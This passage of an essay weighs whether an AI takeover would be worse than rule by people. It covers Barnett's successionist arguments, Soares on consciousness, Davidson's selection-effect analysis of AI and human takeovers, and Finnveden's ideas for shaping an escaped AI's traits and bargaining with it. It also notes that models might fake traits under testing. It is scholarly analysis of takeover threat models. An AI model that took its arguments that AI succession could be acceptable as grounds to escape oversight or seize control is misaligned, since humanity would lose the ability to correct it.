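| Total utilitarianism, which aims to fill the universe with as much well-being as possible | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, perhaps about neutral |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| The interests of people alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

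A total utilitarian doesn't prefer human well-being to anybody else's. Unaligned AI systems would satisfy their own preferences, so Barnett sees no obvious loss in their replacing us if they count morally. He finds a person's wish for a luxury watch no worthier than an AI's seemingly arbitrary wish for paperclips. If a civilisation of paperclip makers felt real satisfaction at every paperclip, a utilitarian would have to count that satisfaction. Human extinction by AI therefore differs from extinction by an asteroid, which would leave nobody to replace us.

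Barnett rejects the second view because it favours a species for its own sake. On that view, a hundred-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths, would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He agrees that killing everybody would be terrible, but doesn't think it far worse than all of us dying of old age over several decades, as we are already set to do.

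The one-in-three figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the model implies that a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. If the benefit of wealth levels off faster, only small risks are worth taking, since even infinite wealth then adds little. Larger risks can be worth taking again if AI also lengthens lives. A person with 40 years left, who could have 120 with AI, would still expect 80 on average after allowing for a one-in-three chance of dying at once.

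That trade is possible only if the AI shares its medicine with people. An AI that takes over and flourishes by itself gives people alive today nothing, so on the third view its happiness can't make up for their deaths. The AI's own flourishing could make the future good only on the first view or something like it.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

A critic in the discussion of Barnett's post accepted the utilitarian standard but disagreed with him about where most of the value will come from. The critic argued that it will come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, because these can produce far more value with the same computing power than ordinary economic activity produces as a by-product. Suppose an economy uses 99.9% of its computers for business, at one unit of value each, and 0.1% for lives designed to be as good as possible, at a million units each. That 0.1% then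 produces about a thousand times as much value as the rest.

If that is right, whether the AI wants good lives to exist matters more than whether it enjoys its work. The critic expected thoughtful humans to end up closer to his values than an AI would. He also thought the people who cared could buy the computers cheaply, because everyone else might spend their money competing for land on Earth or the most attractive stars.

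Barnett replied that happiness is just as valuable when the motive for creating it is selfish, so an AI that gives itself intense bliss adds as much value as one that gives the same bliss to another AI. The critic answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so there would be too few to use a galaxy well. Barnett countered that an aligned AI might leave a small number of humans very rich, whereas unaligned AI systems might form a far larger population with less wealth each, which a total utilitarian could prefer.

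Another commenter, Rohin, used a toy model to explain why he would still bet on humans. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws S sets at random from the million. Yours has an S in a million chance of being among them and gets a weight of 1/S if it is, so its average weight is one in a million, which makes the aligned AI a thousand times better for you.

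The result depends on the AI's values being drawn at random, which Barnett disputes. If there were a 50% chance that pretraining gave the AI humanity's thousand values, yours would get a share of about one in two thousand on average, and the gap would shrink from a thousandfold to twofold.

Barnett also asked whether the model would make us equally afraid of our grandchildren, since utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago and might not last. Rohin said he worried a little about this, but that he shares far more background with future humans than with an AI. Barnett thought that wanting many good experiences to exist is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might reach. Rohin doubted it, because he thinks people become utilitarians partly through feeling pleasure and pain and having empathy. An AI might understand people's feelings without sharing them.

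Barnett is right that few humans are utilitarians, so an AI wouldn't have to care very much to match them. But this mostly lowers the standard of comparison and gives little reason to expect that an AI would use the galaxies well.

### Whether anybody would be there to enjoy it

For those who think only experience matters, all of this assumes that the AI, or something it creates, is conscious. Some utilitarians instead count satisfied preferences whether or not anyone feels them. But if only experience matters, the good-successor test becomes very hard to pass. An AI whose future has a 60% chance of containing consciousness can be worth at most 0.6, even if it would otherwise equal an aligned AI. For an AI to exceed 0.9, we would have to be more than 90% sure that its future would contain consciousness.

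Barnett thinks that consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in animals this different, it can't depend on a rare accident. He adds that most scientific theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information that way too.

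Nate Soares argues the opposite in the essay that contains his scale of futures. He imagines a time machine that takes a random series of actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. The machine would look like a brilliant planner from outside, because factories and defences would go up in the right places in the only surviving history, but it does no thinking. So a process can steer the world very effectively without having any conscious experience.

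In his other example, people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves whenever they sneeze, and this silent remark is what matters morally. A dog's sneeze wouldn't show that the dog says it too, because the sneeze can be explained without it. Clever behaviour in an AI may likewise have an explanation that doesn't involve consciousness.

Soares thinks that if people produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent AIs, there would be about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. Even if all of them were conscious in the remaining 10% of cases, any one AI's chance of being conscious would be at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%, so none would pass the test on this estimate.

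The estimate has a weak basis. Soares calls his figures off the cuff and says that this one may be too extreme. The estimate relies on an incomplete theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out, in which human experience comes from a crude mental shortcut that evolution happened to take. The time machine example shows that steering without experience is possible in principle, but nobody can build a time machine, and real AI systems do something more like thinking. The systems companies build also share methods and much of their training text, so they aren't random, unrelated AIs, and if one is conscious, many others may be.

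The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because octopuses and humans both learn through processes inside their own brains, while training adjusts most AI systems from outside. Rohin noted that the usual training method never shows the system its own reward, so it is unclear what in the system would feel good or bad. He gave about a 20% chance, a figure he called very made up, that pleasure and pain solve a problem that animals have and AI doesn't. He and Barnett both think that AI could be conscious, but neither gives reasons to be as confident as the test requires.

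### Whether favouring our own values is parochial

Barnett attributes his sympathy for unaligned AI partly to cosmopolitanism, the attitude of welcoming minds and ways of life very different from ours. Soares also calls himself a cosmopolitan. He hopes that people will build digital friends with unfamiliar joys, and that our children will have goals that would astonish him. But he expects most of this to be lost if an unaligned AI takes over.

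Soares illustrates his position with alien ant-people, who would happily murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, and the small, harmless Fuzzies, whom the ant-people are about to wipe out. He thinks a cosmopolitan should care about the ant-people even if they don't care about us. But she shouldn't give up some of her concern for the Fuzzies to accommodate neighbours who have none, because being open to other ways of life doesn't mean compromising between every set of values in the universe. Soares would instead bargain with the ant-people for the Fuzzies' safety.

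Soares thinks concern for the Fuzzies comes from us, not from a neutral standard to which all minds would be drawn. Some aliens may share our concern for strangers, but we can't count on that, and an AI might have no more of it than the ant-people do. So someone may prefer human values to an AI's because human values include caring about everybody else, rather than out of favouritism towards humans.

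Soares adds that cosmopolitan value is as hard to achieve as any other human value. It has many separate requirements, such as variety, fairness, freedom from cruelty and somebody to enjoy it. An AI that met most of them could still lose nearly all of the future's value.

That last step relies on the fragility of value, so Grace's doubts about whether learning would leave one value out apply to it too. Soares's first point still holds. Anyone who welcomes an AI's future because it is different has to say what makes the difference good, and will usually name something humans care about.

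### The case for replacing humanity on purpose

Some people would arrange for a successor rather than just accept one. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if we can do so by sacrificing comparatively little. Shiller adds that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with any physical and mental traits we choose. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that such creatures can use the planet's resources to live better lives than ours.

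According to PhilArchive's list of the article's references, Shiller cites Julian Savulescu's argument (2001) that couples should select the best children they could have. Replacing humanity is controversial in a way that this selection isn't, because parents who choose a healthier embryo don't have to die to make room for it.

Shiller's premise gives hardly any reason for humans to disappear if an AI civilisation can use resources beyond Earth. On a single planet, land used to feed people can't be used to power better minds. But an AI civilisation could have billions of galaxies, and Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would use well under a billionth of those resources. The premise then supports creating happy artificial creatures somewhere else. The loss to humanity is also easier to accept as "comparatively small" if people gradually stop having children than if an AI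 kills eight billion of them.

An accidental takeover would be an especially poor way to carry out Shiller's plan, because he assumes that we choose the creatures' traits, and nobody chose this AI's traits.

Choosing an AI's traits may itself be wrong if it means experimenting on beings who matter morally. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a simulated human brain that a company assembles from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before she can think clearly. The company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals to make her safe. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning an AI like this would easily involve serious wrongs, including deception, suffering and wrongful destruction.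 They recommend delaying such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, rather than building wholly unaligned AI.

Their argument makes replacement look worse, because producing a better generation might require many earlier ones like Emma. It also complicates the preference for aligned AI, since some of an aligned AI's obedience might come from treatment we would condemn if someone did it to a person. But it doesn't show that an AI that escaped such treatment would rule well. Like a mistreated child, the AI may deserve an apology and better care, but that doesn't entitle it to decide everyone else's future.

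*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether general intelligence is good for those who have it. No generally intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and ours has invented nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. According to the article, an artificial mind would face the same difficulty whatever it was made of. This is a fair reason not to assume that a successor would last for billions of years. But the article draws a very general lesson from one species that hasn't died out, and an AI in sole control would at least face no risk of nuclear war with a rival.

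These ideas have spread beyond philosophy journals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that support for letting AI succeed humanity has gradually grown. Some "AI successionists" explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, while a more extreme group tried in 2015 to found a religion around an AI god. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind public arguments about AI, includes the hope that machines could carry our legacy into space after biological humans die, with human knowledge and DNA as a kind of time capsule. That prospect might comfort people now, but the capsule would have value later only if somebody could open it, or if a record that nobody reads is worth having.

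### What likeness to us would add

A civilisation could be conscious but otherwise have nothing in common with humans. *What if doing the most good = benevolent AI takeover and human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a utilitarian AI that turns all matter, including people, into "hedonium", a substance that experiences nothing but ecstasy. The writer suspects this may be the best possible future, with perhaps a million times as much happiness as ordinary life, but he doesn't want it and finds the conclusion depressing.

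A commenter who had once faced the same dilemma asked why he trusted only the utilitarian part of himself. If we believe that happiness is good because of our feelings, we should also give weight to our feeling that it would be wrong to turn our mothers into hedonium. A committed hedonist can dismiss the second feeling as a bias left over from evolution, but evolution also produced the first, so the hedonist needs some further reason to trust only that one.

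For anyone who agrees with the commenter, an AI that valued friendship, discovery and jokes would have a future with more of what we think makes a life worth living than bliss alone provides, as long as it was conscious enough to enjoy them. A strict hedonist would still choose hedonium, just as they would choose MacAskill and Moorhouse's happiness machines.

An AI's likeness to humans may also matter to people who die before any of this happens. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that our lives are more meaningful if human-like lives continue after us. He calls this a collective afterlife, and argues that artificial beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could help to provide one. Barnett's three views leave this out. A teacher or a scientist may want somebody to take up her work after her death without caring whether that person is biologically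 human. She would get little from a vast amount of hedonium, but rather more from an AI that continued her work.

Danaher's argument is better as a reason to create artificial companions for our descendants than as a defence of takeover. If an AI killed the scientist's children and then continued her research, few people would say that the AI had given her life more meaning.

Some human-like values would do almost nothing to make the future good. A civilisation of AIs that had learned our love of status might fill its galaxies with monuments, and one that had learned only our taste for comfort might make a few minds very happy and leave the rest of space empty. Curiosity could produce a universe of laboratories with no conscious beings in them. Soares suspects that we might, on reflection, be glad to have even unconscious neighbours, such as a race of crystals with a strange culture and a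 long history. But he thinks much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their dealings with us, and that value would be lost if the takeover killed everyone.

Concern for the welfare of others, including those who are very different, is the human-like value that would help most. An AI with that concern would have reason to find out which systems are conscious, create good lives deliberately, protect its own subprograms from suffering and leave people alive. Killing everyone on Earth for a negligible gain in resources would therefore be evidence that an AI lacks the value on which hopes for the rest of its future mostly depend.

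## Comparison with a future ruled by people

An AI takeover is worse than rule by people only if people would use the same power better, and that depends on which people hold it. A dictator whose AI systems ran the army and the factories could ignore everybody else, because he wouldn't need soldiers or taxpayers. In a society where power is widely shared, millions of people with different values have to bargain with one another. Such a society also doesn't have to do anything ruthless to keep control of its own affairs, whereas the dictator and the AI would both have had to seize power, which is evidence about their character.

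### Whether an AI would behave better than a person

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do so. He first claims that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. People admire patience, honesty and selflessness but often fall short of them, and he thinks today's models already do better.

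His explanation is that people and AI systems get rewards for different things. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. Growing up often rewards it too, since a child who lies about a broken vase and escapes punishment learns that lying works. Parents and police can't watch people all the time or read their minds. Developers can monitor an AI's actions and even its thinking much more closely, and can reward it for kindness far more often than any child is rewarded.

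However, developers can only reward what looks good to them. An early version of Davidson's essay claimed that AI systems only get rewards for being nice and helpful. By May 2025 he had changed this to *appearing* nice and helpful. The difference matters more as AI systems become better than people at the work they do, because good work gets harder to tell from a convincing imitation. Davidson hopes that developers can build up to superhuman systems step by step, presumably using systems they already trust to check slightly better ones. One commenter doubted that any oversight would catch superhuman selfishness.

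Davidson also worries about how training is changing. Developers are running out of text from the internet, so future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming and games. These tasks reward an AI for steady progress, efficient use of resources and tidy code, and might make it dislike running out of time. An AI with such drives could fill the future with things of almost no value to people, much as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Davidson expects some of the training in kindness to survive, so he thinks the AI would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value.

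An AI's job could affect the result, because one that works as a counsellor will probably get much more training in kindness than one that manages warehouses. Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a virtual company, where developers would sometimes check how it treated its colleagues and customers. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to take over, and a better ruler if it did.

Another commenter objected that people also talk more kindly than they act, and that AI systems with similar opportunities and incentives would behave much like people. Models often cooperate generously in economic games, but they have no money of their own to lose.

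### What a seizure of power reveals

We need to compare the AI systems that would seize power with the people who would. Showing that the average AI is kinder than the average person isn't enough, because an average AI or person might never seize power.

Bayes' rule shows how a takeover should change our opinion of whoever carried it out. Let D mean that the ruler has decent values, N that it doesn't, and T that it takes over. Then:

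P(D | T) = P(T | D) × P(D) / [P(T | D) × P(D) + P(T | N) × P(N)]

The numbers below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| Who might seize power | Chance of decent values beforehand | Chance of takeover if decent | Chance of takeover if not decent | Chance of decent values, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI whose decency usually restrains it | 80% | 5% | 50% | 29% |
| An AI whose decency restrains it much less | 80% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
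| A person with the means to take over | 80% | 0.1% | 5% | 7% |

Out of 1,000 AI systems like the one in the top row, 800 are decent, and 40 of those take over. Of the 200 that aren't decent, 100 take over. So 40 of the 140 successful takeovers, or 29%, involve a decent AI. The person starts with the same 80% chance of being decent but ends up with a much lower figure, because a decent person is so unlikely to seize the world.

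Davidson first illustrates this selection effect with two bell curves, one for humans and one for future AI systems. We know a fair amount about human values, since most people like friendship, love and games, so the human curve may be narrow. We know much less about the values of future AI systems, so their curve is wide. The AI average may be better, but the AI curve also includes more terrible cases, and the worst cases are the ones that take over. In his drawing, an AI that seizes power uses the universe less well than a human who seizes power.

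Davidson then argues that someone with very kind goals for the whole world also has a reason to take it over, because power would help to achieve them. People usually hold back because they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI may also hold back because it is corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that the developers failed to instil this restraint, but weaker evidence that they failed to instil good values. The table's middle row covers this case. The argument is reasonable, although, as Davidson accepts, developers who got one part of training wrong probably got others wrong too.

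How much we can learn about an AI from its takeover also depends on what other AI systems would do. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AI systems to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, because this would usually serve their goals without their having to overthrow anyone. If he is right, an AI that seized power anyway would be unusual even among unaligned systems, and we should think worse of it.

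Some of Davidson's commenters thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that takes over may still have most of the values its developers intended. If it is very hard, the AI's values were probably bad from the start, and we learn little from the takeover. One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, so training couldn't select for good ones. Someone who agrees might put the chance of decent values before a takeover at 1% instead of 80%. With the other numbers in the top row unchanged, that chance falls to about 0.1% after a takeover.

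Another commenter pointed out that people who work on alignment have the most influence over close cases, so they should compare worlds where developers barely fail with worlds where they barely succeed. An AI that developers almost managed to align is more likely than most to have kept some human values.

The selection effect on people also depends on how they get control. Davidson expects someone who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. But a commenter noted that if a company guards its models badly, power may go to whoever is willing and able to steal them. If it guards them well, the likely rulers are the people already in charge of the company or the government, who may be ambitious but didn't necessarily have to be criminals to get there.

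### Whether a ruthless person would rule badly

The table gives only the chance of decent values, not how bad the other cases would be. Suppose that rule by anyone decent is worth 1 and rule by an AI without decent values is worth 0. In the top row, AI takeover is then worth 0.29 on average. Human takeover is worth more than that if a ruthless person's rule is worth at least 0.23, even though such a person would very likely be in charge. The ruthless person's rule would have to be worth about 0.64 for human takeover to match takeover by the more promising AI in the middle row.

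There are good reasons to think that a selfish ruler might leave other people a good life. Davidson observes that people are often cruel because it gets them something, such as obedience or money. A ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from cruelty. In a related discussion, a commenter argued that with an obedient superintelligence, kindness would take almost no effort. The ruler could tell it to make the world better for people and pick one of the plans it suggested, so he would only need to want to help others slightly more than he wanted to hurt them. No ruler in history has been in that position, since even the most powerful had to worry about losing power and dying. The commenter strongly distrusted a certain head of an AI company, but guessed that the man would still produce a very good future if he had absolute power.

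Distance might also limit the harm a dictator does. A tyrant can have horrible opinions about how his neighbours should live without caring what happens in another galaxy. One of Davidson's commenters therefore expected life to be bad where the dictator could see it, somewhat better within easy reach of his messages, and pretty good everywhere else. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would have no reason to leave distant galaxies to other people, since he could send machines to turn those galaxies into stores of energy for himself. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that self-interest needn't have a natural limit, because a person could want ever more copies of himself or shrines to his own image.

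A ruthless person in power could also do active harm. Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI systems to commit atrocities out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have no interest in tormenting anyone, and developers will try not to reward cruelty. This advantage is less certain for an AI that acquired human-like values by accident, since those could include spite, but the person who seizes power may already be cruel.

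Commenters disagreed over whether a human ruler would at least keep humanity alive. One argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, because most of what we want beyond food and safety, whether to be loved or to make everyone cower, requires other people. Another answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator who could build AI companions funnier, friendlier and braver than any human might replace nearly everybody. The first commenter doubted that most people would be satisfied with such company, and added that as long as humans survive, a terrible society might still improve.

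That last hope is weaker if the dictator never dies. A person with superhuman AI might get rid of ageing, guard against assassins and leave machines in charge overnight. This would weaken the reassurance one commenter found in the fact that human rulers grow old, need sleep and want people to love them.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would be extremely intelligent and should avoid huge blunders, for example when responding to a threat from a rival. Davidson says a human ruler could avoid them too by following an AI's advice. However, the ruler might not want to hear it.

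Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he describes his essay as a rough note and is less confident than usual in its conclusions. The same arguments led one reader to think, with significant uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better on average. The AI looks safer to people who worry mainly about cruelty, but those who worry mainly about a universe full of something worthless have more reason to prefer a human ruler, who probably at least enjoys friendship, food and music.

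### Whether a free society would agree on what is good

Neither Davidson's argument about ruthless characters nor the table counts much against a broad society that keeps control of AI. The doubt is whether such a society would do anything very good with the universe.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to the right view of what makes the future good and then want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that, under the right conditions, even a dictator might work out what was truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

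MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful, even about a free society. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but that agreement, like the agreement between theories of well-being, may not last once a civilisation can build whatever it likes. People have also done very little moral reflection, and more of it could make their views diverge, like the train lines in Scott Alexander's analogy.

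Moral progress is weak evidence of convergence too. Our values came from the history we are judging, so it isn't surprising that we approve of where it has led. If China had been the first country to industrialise, modern values might be less individualistic. Much past progress also happened because the victims of injustice protested and went on strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and a company could design digital minds that never complained.

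Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but people would still choose which advisers to use and whether to listen to them. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to get what they already want. People might also not act on the values they would reach through long reflection. For example, a man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a thousand years of ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

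A more promising argument is that selfish wishes are easier to satisfy than generous ones, so even a slightly generous person might spend most of their money on others if they were rich enough. The evidence from billionaires isn't encouraging, though. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of those earnings.

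MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that the prospects are poor whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If they don't exist, people who reflect in different ways may not reach the same conclusions. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences were best, or which kind of brain produced the most happiness. Carlsmith's worry about the differences between humans therefore becomes more serious as people become more powerful.

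Many people think that humans would agree with each other after enough reflection, while aliens and AI systems would reach different views. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than two alternatives. One is that hardly anybody would agree with anybody. The other is that a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would reach the same view, perhaps because the arguments for it are much stronger or because having good experiences reveals their value. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to one exact idea of the best future.

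If they are right, rule by people has less of an advantage over rule by an AI than it seems. When people disagree about what is valuable, a future shaped by other people's values may be almost as bad by your standard as one shaped by an AI's. An AI that reflected on its values might also come to share those that most people agree on. But these points concern a near-best future, which is a very narrow target. Someone who would be content with happy people and no atrocities has far more in common with other people than with the AI. The AI would also have to want to reflect, and one that had acquired a fixed liking for puzzles might see no reason to.

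### Bargaining instead of agreement

People don't have to agree if they can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but might get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

Moral views can work the same way. Suppose most people want a comfortable common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A similar division might satisfy the two groups in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of which thinks a great future must remain recognisably human, while the other thinks it must be radically different and may belong to AI successors.

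Trade helps most when people want different things. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy, one with bliss and the other with knowledge, dividing the galaxies won't satisfy both. They may find a compromise, such as blissful people who also know a great deal. But if each group wants one very particular arrangement of matter, a compromise may be hardly better than dividing the galaxies.

The clearest advantage of a broad society over a takeover by either a few people or an AI is that people with rare moral views can buy or bargain for what they care about. If one person in a thousand would reach the right moral view and want to act on it, a world of eight billion people would contain about eight million such people. A group of ten rulers chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of including even one. An AI that ruled alone would not need to bargain with anyone, so even if it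 held many different values, any value it lacked would go unrepresented.

A free society can still ruin its own future. The majority might ban something that only a minority values, as majorities have often done. One commenter, who is bisexual and remembers the 1980s, thought voters then might have approved a plan to "cure" gay and transgender people by rewriting their minds. Voters have also elected leaders who then destroyed their democracies. Germany recovered from this, but a country might not recover if the leader it elected controlled a superintelligence.

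Threats could be worse still. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torment a great many animals unless Bob gives her his galaxies. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standard than if she had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if bad things count for more than good ones, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could wipe out most of the future's value. Threats need more than one party, so a single ruler on Earth would face fewer of them. This counts in favour of a sole ruler, but only weakly if the ruler is a sadist.

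MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Some of these arguments raised his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. On this estimate, rule by people falls far short of the ideal, so an AI wouldn't have to be perfect to do as well. But it would have to do something valuable with a great many galaxies, not just spare the Earth.

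### Guesses about human and AI control

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked people in the field whether, by their own values, an unaligned AI would create a future worth almost nothing or one with substantial value. He thought people who work on alignment, himself included, had not considered this enough.

One respondent compared human and AI control with a future under his own control, guided by the values he would have after reflection. He guessed that control by humanity would be worth about two thirds as much as that future, and control by an AI that had seized power about a ninth as much. On these figures, human control is six times as valuable as AI control. He had almost no confidence in the exact numbers, which also leave out any value from trade.

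His estimate of two thirds relies on an optimistic view of people. He expected that under human control, more than half of the resources outside our galaxy would go to whatever people favoured after careful reflection. He thought people who didn't reflect would probably have little interest in distant galaxies and would spend their money competing for status in ways that used few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse question both points, since people may still disagree after reflecting, and those competing for status might want bigger galactic monuments than their rivals. If humanity would keep a quarter of the value instead of two thirds, and the estimate of a ninth for AI is right, human control would be only a little more than twice as good as AI control.

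The respondent set aside acausal trade, in which neither side causes the other to act. Two civilisations may be too far apart ever to exchange a message, but each might predict what the other would do. If each makes some of what the other values because it expects the other to do the same, both can gain. Even a paperclip maximiser might therefore use part of a galaxy for something that we would value, if a distant civilisation wanted it and was making paperclips in return.

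The respondent guessed that perhaps half the value of AI control would come from acausal trade, and that gains from trade might be about 10% of the value of our universe. He didn't assume that the gain would be the same under either kind of ruler, but if a tenth is added to both, AI control is worth about 0.21 and human control about 0.77. The ratio of human to AI control then falls from six to less than four. In a conversation for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt also counts acausal trade when he considers a paperclip maximiser. He notes that a democratic humanity could decide to hand over to AI successors, so human control now needn't be permanent.

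A critic in Neyman's thread asked why we should assume that these values are positive. His best guess was that an unaligned AI in control of the universe would have negative value, partly because he gives some weight to moral views that focus on suffering. He also worried that distant civilisations could make threats as well as offers, and that an unaligned AI might compete with better civilisations to manipulate vulnerable minds elsewhere. If most of our influence on the universe comes through dealings with distant civilisations, an AI could do more harm far away than good here.

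The respondent replied that carrying out a threat wastes resources, so sensible civilisations would seldom do it. He doubted that extortion would capture more than 5% of resources and expected twice as much from trade. He also guessed that the worst use of a computer might be about five times as bad as the best use is good, but he saw no strong reason for an AI to choose the worst use. At that ratio, if an AI devoted 5% of its resources to the best things and 1% to the worst, the good and the harm would cancel out. So someone can expect an AI to devote far more resources to good things than to bad ones and still doubt that its rule would be better than an empty universe.

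These figures affect which problems seem most urgent, though nobody has evidence that could settle them, least of all the ones about civilisations we can never contact. Neyman puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%, which gives a 15% chance of both. Raising the chance of avoiding takeover by one percentage point would add 0.2 points to that 15%, compared with 0.75 points for the same increase in the chance that people use their control extremely well.

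This calculation assigns no value to futures run by AI. If a takeover had a 5% chance of going extremely well, each percentage point cut from the risk of takeover would add only 0.15 percentage points to the chance of an extremely good future. If the critic is right that AI control is worse than nothing, avoiding a takeover matters more than Neyman's formula implies.

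## Whether such values should be kept, corrected or left to change

Once an AI has permanent control, people can do little about its values. Anyone who wants to influence them has to act earlier, while developers are still training the system, or perhaps during a takeover. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden describes a possible period in which misaligned AI systems have escaped and could plausibly seize full control, but humanity still has a chance of stopping them. Both sides might then do better by making a deal than by going to war.

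The question matters if developers can influence some of an AI's traits but can't make it corrigible. If they could choose all of its traits, they would presumably make it safe. Finnveden thinks such partial control could happen because corrigibility may be an unnatural trait for a capable agent, whereas a lack of spite might be fairly easy to instil.

### Traits to prefer in an AI that might escape

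Much of Finnveden's list concerns how an AI would treat others of comparable power, such as humans, aliens or rival AI systems. He would like it to have no spiteful preferences, meaning no wish to frustrate others' aims for the sake of it. Sadism in humans suggests that spite can arise naturally. He thinks it may be more likely in AI systems trained only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss.

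He would also prefer an AI that gains less from each additional galaxy. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and humanity offers it 40% of the universe for peace. If value is proportional to resources, war is worth 0.5 to the AI and peace 0.4, so it fights. If value grows with the square root of resources, peace is worth about 0.63 and war still 0.5, so it accepts the offer.

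"Porous" values, which others can satisfy using few resources, would help too. An AI that wanted every civilisation to keep a garden of blue flowers could get much of what it wanted by trading. The AI's decision theory, its method of choosing between actions, might also matter, because some methods favour the acausal trade that Neyman's respondent hoped for.

Other traits concern people directly. An AI with a slight wish for humans to get what they want might leave them a small utopia, and Finnveden suggests that our conduct could affect this. An AI that had absorbed a sense of justice might be kinder to people who had taken its welfare seriously than to those who hadn't. But a sense of justice could also lead to a grudge, so relying on it is risky if the developers have treated the AI like Emma, the simulated brain that a company confines and modifies.

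Finnveden is more sceptical about trying to instil human-like values in general. Human values are complex, and he doubts that any method could give an AI a large share of them unless it was also good enough to make the AI safe. Barnett would reply that pretraining on human writing already gives an AI many of these values. The experiments on personas give both of them some support. Models pick up whole characters from text, but the training on insecure code showed that a malicious character can easily replace a helpful one. A developer who hopes for a kind character should therefore test separately for spite.

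Finnveden wants researchers to vary a model's training and see how its personality changes, to learn which traits are easy to influence. He worries that fine-tuning may produce only a shallow fix, which works in the cases developers can test and fails once people have lost control. A trait that appears after a large change, such as different pretraining data, may be somewhat more likely to go deeper. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and release the one with the best traits. He calls this a hail-mary effort, partly because a model that knew what the testers wanted could fake those traits.

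### Making failure less bad

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argued earlier for "fail-safe" measures, which would reduce suffering if control of the AI failed. He thinks avoiding the worst futures may be much easier than getting everything right, and that people with very different values could support the attempt.

Gloor proposes giving the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal, to be used if the main goal fails certain safety checks. For example, an AI meant to fill the galaxies with happy people might stop expanding if it found that the people were miserable. Somebody would have to choose checks that people with different values could accept, and make sure the checks worked at the right moment. Gloor also suggests that early experiments use "dummy goals", which would be easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress with, and likely to lead to a decent outcome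 if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Both proposals suit an AI whose programmers write down its goals, but the developers of language models don't do this. The nearest equivalent today might be training a model to do very little when it is unsure whether it is helping. Finnveden's worry about shallow fixes would apply to that training too.

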